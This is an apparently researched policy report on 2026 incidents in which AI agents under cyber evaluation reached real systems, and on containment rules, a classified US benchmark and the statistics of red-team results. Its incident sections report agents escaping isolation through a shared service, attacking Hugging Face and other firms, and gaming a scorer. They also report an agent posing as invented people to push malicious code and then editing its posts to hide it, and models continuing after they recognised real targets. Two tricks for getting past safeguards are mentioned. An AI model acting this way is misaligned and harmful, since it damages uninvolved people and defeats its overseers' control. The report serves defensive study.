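The models that attacked Zero Energy had no internet connection, so they could harm only a fictional company. Several tests in 2026 lacked this isolation, or were less isolated than the testers believed. AI agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into at least three other organisations. They also tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls the breaches by three companies' models the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies without authorisation. All these cases happened during capability evaluations, with the developers' usual cyber safeguards off.

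### OpenAI's evaluation and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, that service had unknown flaws, and the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had assumed that a machine without its own internet connection was isolated.

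Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

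Three outsiders, two from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

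Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents went looking for the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they broke into another company mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. The investigators understand that OpenAI had built no such check.

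The investigators' counts are more reliable than their account of motives. They had a copy of the main message board, and they traced a random sample of messages to confirm that they had records of nearly all the agents involved. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, the company could remove non-public information from their report, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they also did not assess how well the company had responded.

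OpenAI's own report describes several occasions when staff could have stopped the agents.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training | None reported |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing the shared service during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
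| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security alert pointed to ExploitGym again | OpenAI began stopping the runs and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

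Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert matters most because it reached the right people two weeks before the breach, and they correctly traced it to the evaluation. They may have been less worried because agents in a cyber test are supposed to carry out attacks. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about in early July, but agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart.

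OpenAI has since put high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation and extended its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If on-call staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says, in hindsight, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The rule about pausing is the more important change, because staff let the run continue in June and an alert alone would not have been enough.

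### The tests run with Irregular

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs and reports that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of them. All six were capture-the-flag tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

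In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website domain matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

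The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

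The earliest incident dates from April, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has promised closer monitoring of its tests and more thorough checks on the firms that help run them.

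According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the test whose invented company name matched a real domain was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database without permission. Irregular had checked the name but had not found the real domain. Because it used the same test for several customers, the mistake affected several developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website.

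Meta disclosed a similar breach in August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that leading AI companies trust one startup, Irregular, to test their models. An outside evaluator can reuse a good test for many customers, but its mistakes can then affect all of them.

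Irregular disabled the test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to check before each run that no invented name matches a real one. Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, objects that Irregular doesn't make clear what went wrong. Repeated checks would help if the real domain became a problem only after Irregular had designed the test, but if the first check missed a domain that was already there, another check of the same kind could miss it too.

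These incidents were very rare, occurring in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. A reviewer who read 100 of Anthropic's records at random would have had less than a 1-in-200 chance of seeing one. Irregular also reports that models usually went astray late, after hundreds of steps, so reading only the start of each run would not have helped.

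### UK AISI's tests with the internet on

The rate was much higher in UK AISI's tests. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, about 8% of the total.

Unlike Anthropic, the institute knew that its agents were online. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had assumed that the agents would use the internet only to prepare attacks on the range. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

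In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

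Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

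In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. As at OpenAI, an apparently impossible task may have led agents to reach outsiders' systems. But UK AISI says this does not fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself. UK AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and is restricting what agents in its ranges can reach. It is also introducing checks that each task has a solution within the rules, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

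### The September test in full simulation

In September, UK AISI reported on a test that studied the same kind of behaviour entirely in simulation. The institute recorded how often agents, without being asked, carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, against targets outside their scope. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

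The assumption that a model would stay within its scope proved wrong here, but the failure did no harm. No outsider needed a warning, and the institute could repeat the test as often as it liked. It could also compare two models under the same conditions, which is impossible with accidents.

The result is awkward for OpenAI, whose safety overview describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding finds the comparison between the two generations unintentionally comical. OpenAI's claim and UK AISI's result could both be true, because OpenAI's evaluations used different tasks and UK AISI counted completed attacks. Some of Sol's attempts may have failed, in which case part of the gap reflects Astra's greater skill, though this makes little difference to a company that is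 attacked.

The test also makes Anthropic's three incidents less reassuring. A newer model may be more likely to stop when it recognises a real target, but it is also better at completing an attack if it continues.

### Rules for containing a test

These cases suggest five rules for anyone who runs a red-team exercise with AI agents.

Organisers should verify that test machines are isolated. In Irregular's tests, trying to open a public web page from the test machine would have revealed the mistake. The same check would not have exposed the problem at OpenAI, because its machines had no direct internet connection. For a strong model, a red team, perhaps using a model of similar ability, should try to escape the test environment before the real test begins. This check should cover every shared service the agents can use, and organisers should repeat it after each change to the network.

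**The scope should be written down and accurate.** UK AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but, as OpenAI (2026) notes, the prompt did not explain how they could use the open internet. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. It also made a false statement about internet access, which gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

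Some evidence suggests that instructions help. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary and changed the software as well as the instructions. Tests still need to be isolated from real systems, since Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised that a system was real. The organisations involved also need the scope in writing, so that each knows who is responsible for closing the connection.

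The scope should also cover impossible tasks. Zero Energy's designers did not know whether anyone could solve it, and organisers would learn little about the strongest models from a benchmark made only of tasks with known solutions. Rather than exclude tasks that may be unsolvable, organisers could let an agent report that it has found no permitted route, and end the run without counting this as worse than any other failure.

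**Organisers should monitor the test while it runs**, but this is difficult. Irregular points out that ordinary security software flags most of what an agent does in a cyber test, because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. In a closed range, organisers can instead watch where the agent connects and treat any contact with an outside address as a violation, however innocent it looks. If the agent may use the internet, somebody has to judge its actions, which makes monitoring slower and less reliable.

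**Someone should have the authority to stop a test.** In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether strange behaviour justified interrupting an important test, and decided it did not. UK AISI's staff ended everything within an hour. Organisers should list in advance the events that stop a run automatically, such as any contact with an outside system, and require a senior person's approval to restart it. Otherwise whoever is on duty has to argue for stopping, often in the middle of the night and against colleagues with a deadline. Irregular's customers, for example, typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

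Before the exercise, organisers should agree on deadlines for notifying the people affected and collect contact details for the large platforms that agents are likely to misuse, such as code-sharing sites. A stolen password remains useful to anyone who finds it, so each day of delay can add to the harm. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic took three days after identifying its incidents to notify the three organisations affected, and was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, told the company on 3 August that its model was involved. The Record reported in August that questions about legal liability and disclosure standards remained open.

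### Are live targets ever worth the risk?

Irregular makes the strongest argument for allowing internet access in tests. A model that has to work offline may appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer may release it with weak safeguards. That error could harm far more people than one badly contained test. The Hugging Face breach also showed how quickly agents could move through a working company's systems, which no closed range had shown.

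However, nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that OpenAI's models harmed an uninvolved third party before the company had finished its internal tests. Loose containment can also invalidate a test's results by making it easier for an agent to cheat.

The reasons for giving an agent internet access do much less to justify giving it live targets. An agent may need to read documentation or download a tool, but organisers can copy the common tools and documents into the range, or allow connections to a short list of sites. They can also make the targets realistic without involving anyone else. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. The organisers buy the product and let the model attack their own copy.

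Tests on a cyber range leave out the staff, security operations centres and years of accumulated mistakes that only a real organisation has. An exercise like CISA's could include them, at a company that has asked for the test and has trusted agents (insiders who know about the test) who can halt it. A human operator should approve each of the AI agent's actions that could affect the live network. Waiting for approval would slow the agent down, so organisers would have to measure its speed separately on a range.

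A company that agrees to take part in an exercise can consent only for itself. In July, OpenAI's agents used an account at one outside service and a customer's system at another on their way into Hugging Face. A company's network has many connections to suppliers like these, so the organisers would also need the suppliers' permission or would have to block the agent from reaching them.

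## The classified US benchmark under Executive Order 14409

When evaluations run by companies and UK AISI went wrong in July, the US government was already building its own test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to keep the method secret. Agencies are meant to test a new model shortly before its release, and the order sets no annual date.

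### What Section 3 creates

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's result.

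The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

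The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. Several news reports instead describe them as a period before public release, which would normally come later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers a week is still within the framework. An earlier draft had 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his AI adviser David Sacks, who welcomed the shorter period because it lets companies take part without delaying their releases.

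Section 2, which deals with defenders, directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models in some cases. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It does not require any test of whether these organisations could detect or stop an attack.

### What a developer can refuse

A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still assess it. As Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says in Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, the NSA would probably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so a developer that declined would get the label only after release, when the NSA could use the model like any other customer. The label alone creates no legal duty under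 the order.

Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section nevertheless creates what a mandatory scheme would need, a government benchmark that shows when a model has become dangerous. Congress could later attach a licensing requirement to the existing label.

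Some critics think a de facto licence already exists. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites two events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for the administration's approval before a broad launch in July. The think tank, which opposes the administration on much else, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that every developer now knows what the government can do to a company that displeases it.

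The benchmark played no known part in these events. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the action against Anthropic as apparently a response to a jailbreak report from Amazon, not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. So the critics have good evidence that the government can stop a release by other means, which a company must consider when it receives a "voluntary" request. The critics have much less evidence about the framework itself, since few people have seen it.

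### What was public by December 2026

The deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House would not disclose the framework even though it is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only companies taking part in the process would get the details, and that the order does not require publication.

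On 4 August officials went through the framework with industry staff. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that it was finished and described the companies as reviewing the current draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still could not find out which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could decide whether UK AISI continues to test American models before launch.

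The NSA has also disclosed little. In August its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early December there seems to have been no public report of any model receiving the "covered" label. The NSA may have designated none, or it may have designated several and told only their developers.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a leak, reported by Politico, that the vetting would focus on US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, it would miss many of the open-weight models that the NCSC expects to catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. The NSA could still run its benchmark on these models, but it could not arrange early access to them, and nobody could withdraw a dangerous one.

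### CAISI's agreements and the White House accord

CAISI was testing unreleased models long before the order. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards so it could look for national-security risks. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the agreements also cover assessments after release, and that specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS.

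CAISI's work is broader than the NSA's benchmark because it also covers biological and chemical weapons and includes some testing of safeguards. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) mentions two tricks that got past Anthropic's protections: claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and substituting characters in the text. Anthropic says it has fixed both.

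CAISI's position is weaker than this record suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. In June the administration told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the decisive role, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies to be consulted.

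The third arrangement is an accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, and until December it had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which is called the "Super Intelligence Force" and which the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what they agreed:

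- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for these controls, and will aim to have had an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

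Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors could start work a month before they have minimum standards to check against. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues for rules for auditors as well, partly to protect careful audit firms from cheaper, careless ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the risk is real because each company chooses its own auditor.

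The accord's controls seem designed for accidents like those in July. An auditor who checks them would learn about a developer's containment but very little about what a criminal could do with the released model.

The table shows which companies have a known role in each arrangement.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Since 2024, later renegotiated | Reviewed a draft and attended the August meeting | Signed |
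| Google | Since May 2026 | Reviewed a draft | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Attended the August meeting | Not among the signatories |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not among CAISI's five partners | Attended the August meeting | Signed |
| xAI and its parent company SpaceX | Since May 2026 | No reported role | Signed |

Attending a meeting is not the same as submitting a model, so the middle column shows only who has probably read the framework.

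### Testing each new model

A test before every release finds new abilities much sooner than a yearly exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, succeeded in every run. An exercise held each August would have tested Sol in 2026 but not Astra until August 2027, nine months after criminals could start trying to misuse it. Under the framework, the government could have known about Astra's new ability before the release and had time to warn defenders.

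A month is enough to run an existing test. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, but had spent five months building the range. If a new model solves everything in the NSA's benchmark, the agency will learn that the model is above the threshold but not how far above, and it will have no time to build a harder test. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says the framework could leave gaps if the review is too short, developers decline to take part, or the criteria cover too few models.

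The 30-day access period depends on a planned release, which is awkward because some of the danger comes before release. One of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the access period would never begin for a model like that, although a developer may ask the government about any model under development. The order also does not specify whether an updated version counts as a new model, even though UK AISI got different results from two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

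Other gaps appear after release. Safeguards then face far more attackers, and the jailbreak report that apparently led to the June export controls concerned a model already on the market. People also find better tools for a model and run it with larger budgets. A model that fell just short of the threshold in a test on a small budget might reach it six months later, but the order doesn't require a second test. A score for one model also doesn't predict what a large group of agents can do together, such as the about 1,200 that acted together in July.

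The benchmark also does not test the defenders. The NSA's score for a model would be the same for both organisations that CISA attacked in 2026, even though one was far less prepared than the other. Only an exercise that includes an organisation's own staff could find that gap, and it can be run without waiting for a new model.

### The dispute over secrecy

The main argument for classification is that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), one of the order's critics, explains this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Secret tasks are also harder for developers to train on, by accident or on purpose.

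The Semafor columnist who defends the White House also argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework's real purpose is to let the government learn before others what new models can do in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This argument is less reassuring than the first, because the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and may sometimes benefit from a weakness that a hospital would want fixed.

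Critics complain that the people who need the results, starting with the developers, can't check or use them. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls the classification "egregious" and points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. If the NSA found that a model was good at a particular kind of attack, the engineer responsible for its safeguards might not be allowed to read the finding. The agency can share assessments when it thinks this is appropriate, which may solve the problem, but outsiders can't tell how often it does.

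Defenders have a similar difficulty. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office stated that AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that they did not name the affected systems or give a timetable for replacing them. The warning was useful, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the call to upgrade, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). But a bank with hundreds of encrypted systems would not learn from it which to replace first, though a list of the weak systems would also have helped attackers choose targets.

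Congress is the third group. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and leaves no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that lawmakers need the framework to write their own rules on frontier AI. Congress may soon press harder. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised more oversight of AI companies. Committees can receive classified briefings, which would let some members check the NSA's work. Researchers and the public would still have to trust it because, as Aya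 Ibrahim says in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, they can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

Considering each document separately resolves much of this dispute. The case for hiding the test tasks is strong, because publishing them would ruin the test. The case for hiding the threshold is less clear, because an exact figure might reveal what the tasks measure, but a general description probably would not. The framework contains rules for access, confidentiality and the choice of partners, and the White House does not treat it as classified, so the argument about adversaries hardly applies to it. The White House has given no security reason for withholding the framework, and nobody gave one for withholding the report on the 2024 exercise in Virginia.

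The NSA could also publish part of its results for a covered model, or at least announce the designation. UK AISI published the success rates, costs and test conditions for Zero Energy without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Announcing a designation would add little to what criminals already know about which models to steal or misuse, because developers advertise their models' cyber abilities.

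### The October proposals

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, accepts the classified benchmark and tries to make it more trustworthy. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and specialists with clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another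 assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable.

The added time could be a problem if the whole review has to fit into 30 days. The centres would be independent of AI developers, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch a technical error, such as a test that gave a model too small a budget, because the NSA would have little reason to resist the correction. They would be less well placed to object if the agency set the threshold to suit its own interests.

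Liu also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. There are currently no public criteria. The Center for American Progress warns that the administration could in theory give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to spot. They would also help the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions, which currently can't tell whether they qualify or how to apply. The administration does not appear to have replied to either proposal by early December.

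## What the cases show about the gaps that remain

The NSA's benchmark is the most secretive of the six cases, but all of them leave something important untested.

| Case | What it tested | Realism | AI safeguards | Defenders present | Result published | Repairs checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Military networks and chain of command | Real networks; simulated power and telephone systems | No AI | Yes, without warning | Much of it, years later | Planned for later exercises |
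| CISA's exercises | Operators' networks and staff; response plans in the tabletops | Real networks; discussion only in the tabletops | No AI attacker reported | Yes | A few reports, without names | One alert, in the 2024 report |
| Exercises on model safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and resistance to hijacking | Real models, mostly on invented tasks | On | No | In detail for the competitions, not for CAMLIS | Developers report repairs but no retest figures |
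| UK AISI's ranges | Models' ability to attack | Simulated networks | Off | No | Yes, without attack instructions | Router error due for correction |
| Tests that reached real systems | Models' ability to attack | Simulated targets, then real ones by accident | Off | Only the victims' own | Yes, after the incidents | OpenAI's first repair failed within a day |
| NSA benchmark | Models' ability to attack | Secret | Secret | Not required by the order | No | Unknown |

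All five cases with public results found weaknesses, but the organisers rarely checked whether repairs had worked. The cases differ mainly in which part of an attack they leave out. CISA's red team faced real staff on real networks, with no reported use of a frontier model. UK AISI's ranges had frontier models but no staff. The hijacking competition kept safeguards on but ended once the agent had done something harmful and hidden it. No published exercise has set a frontier model, with its safeguards on, against an organisation whose defenders were trying to stop it, so anyone estimating the size of the preparedness gaps has to rely on tests of the separate parts.

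### Found flaws and clean results

A red team that breaks in proves that a gap exists, at least under the conditions of the test, but one that fails proves only that the attacks it tried did not work with the skill and time it had. Real attackers can try other attacks, and nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The exercise measures safety without improving it, but when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, many people think the model will be safe afterwards.

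Zero Energy illustrates how little assurance a clean review may give. The NCSC's review reportedly found no complete route to the goal, but the Astra models, with some help from the router error, then found one in every run they completed.

Successes need checking too, because a model may have cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Once the testers have ruled out cheating, a single success proves the gap exists, but failures can't rule one out, however many there are.

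### How much a series of failures rules out

If every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another, a record with no successes gives an upper bound on that chance. A model that succeeds with probability *p* in each run will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

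| Runs, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

UK AISI typically gives each model ten runs on The Last Ones. A model that fails all ten might still succeed about one time in four over many more runs.

If the true success rate were at the 3% bound, testers would have a 5% chance of seeing all 100 attempts fail. An attacker who then made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule this out, testers have to make many more attempts than the attacker is likely to make.

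Money is not always the obstacle. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Three hundred runs would cost about $25,500 with Opus and less than $360 with DeepSeek. Criminals pay the same prices and can make up for a low success rate by trying more often.

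When some runs succeed, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which gives a range of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. At the lower limit, a model would finish three or more of ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The newer version of the model finished 6 of 10 runs, which gives a range of about 26% to 88%, so the two ranges mostly overlap. A perfect score also leaves some doubt, since GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy give a lower bound of 78%, by the same formula as for a series of failures.

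### A new target or a better-equipped attacker

These bounds apply only to further runs of the same test, with the same model, network, budget and tools. A hundred runs on one network still sample only one network. For instance, every run on Zero Energy had the same router error, so more runs would not have shown how the models perform without it.

To estimate the share of companies a model could break into, testers would have to attack a random sample of companies. They could then apply the formula to companies instead of runs. If all ten companies in a sample kept the model out, up to 26% of companies might still be vulnerable. CISA's assessments come closest to this, but the operators it assesses are volunteers rather than a random sample.

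A better-equipped attacker has a different success rate. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that no model UK AISI tested could solve The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped 100 runs at 20 million tokens each would have seen every run fail, and could have reported an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for that budget, but it would not have applied to a criminal who used several times as many tokens.

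It can also be wrong to assume that runs are independent. In UK AISI's July tests, one bad run could lead to others, so the 122 runs contained less information than 122 independent runs would have. Human attackers learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt is probably better than their first.

CSET points out that how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model, and the network they attack. Testing the model alone might cover the first two, but it leaves out the network. The network seems to matter a lot, since the SOCs of CISA's two organisations coped very differently with the same red team.

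### Estimating what two teams both missed

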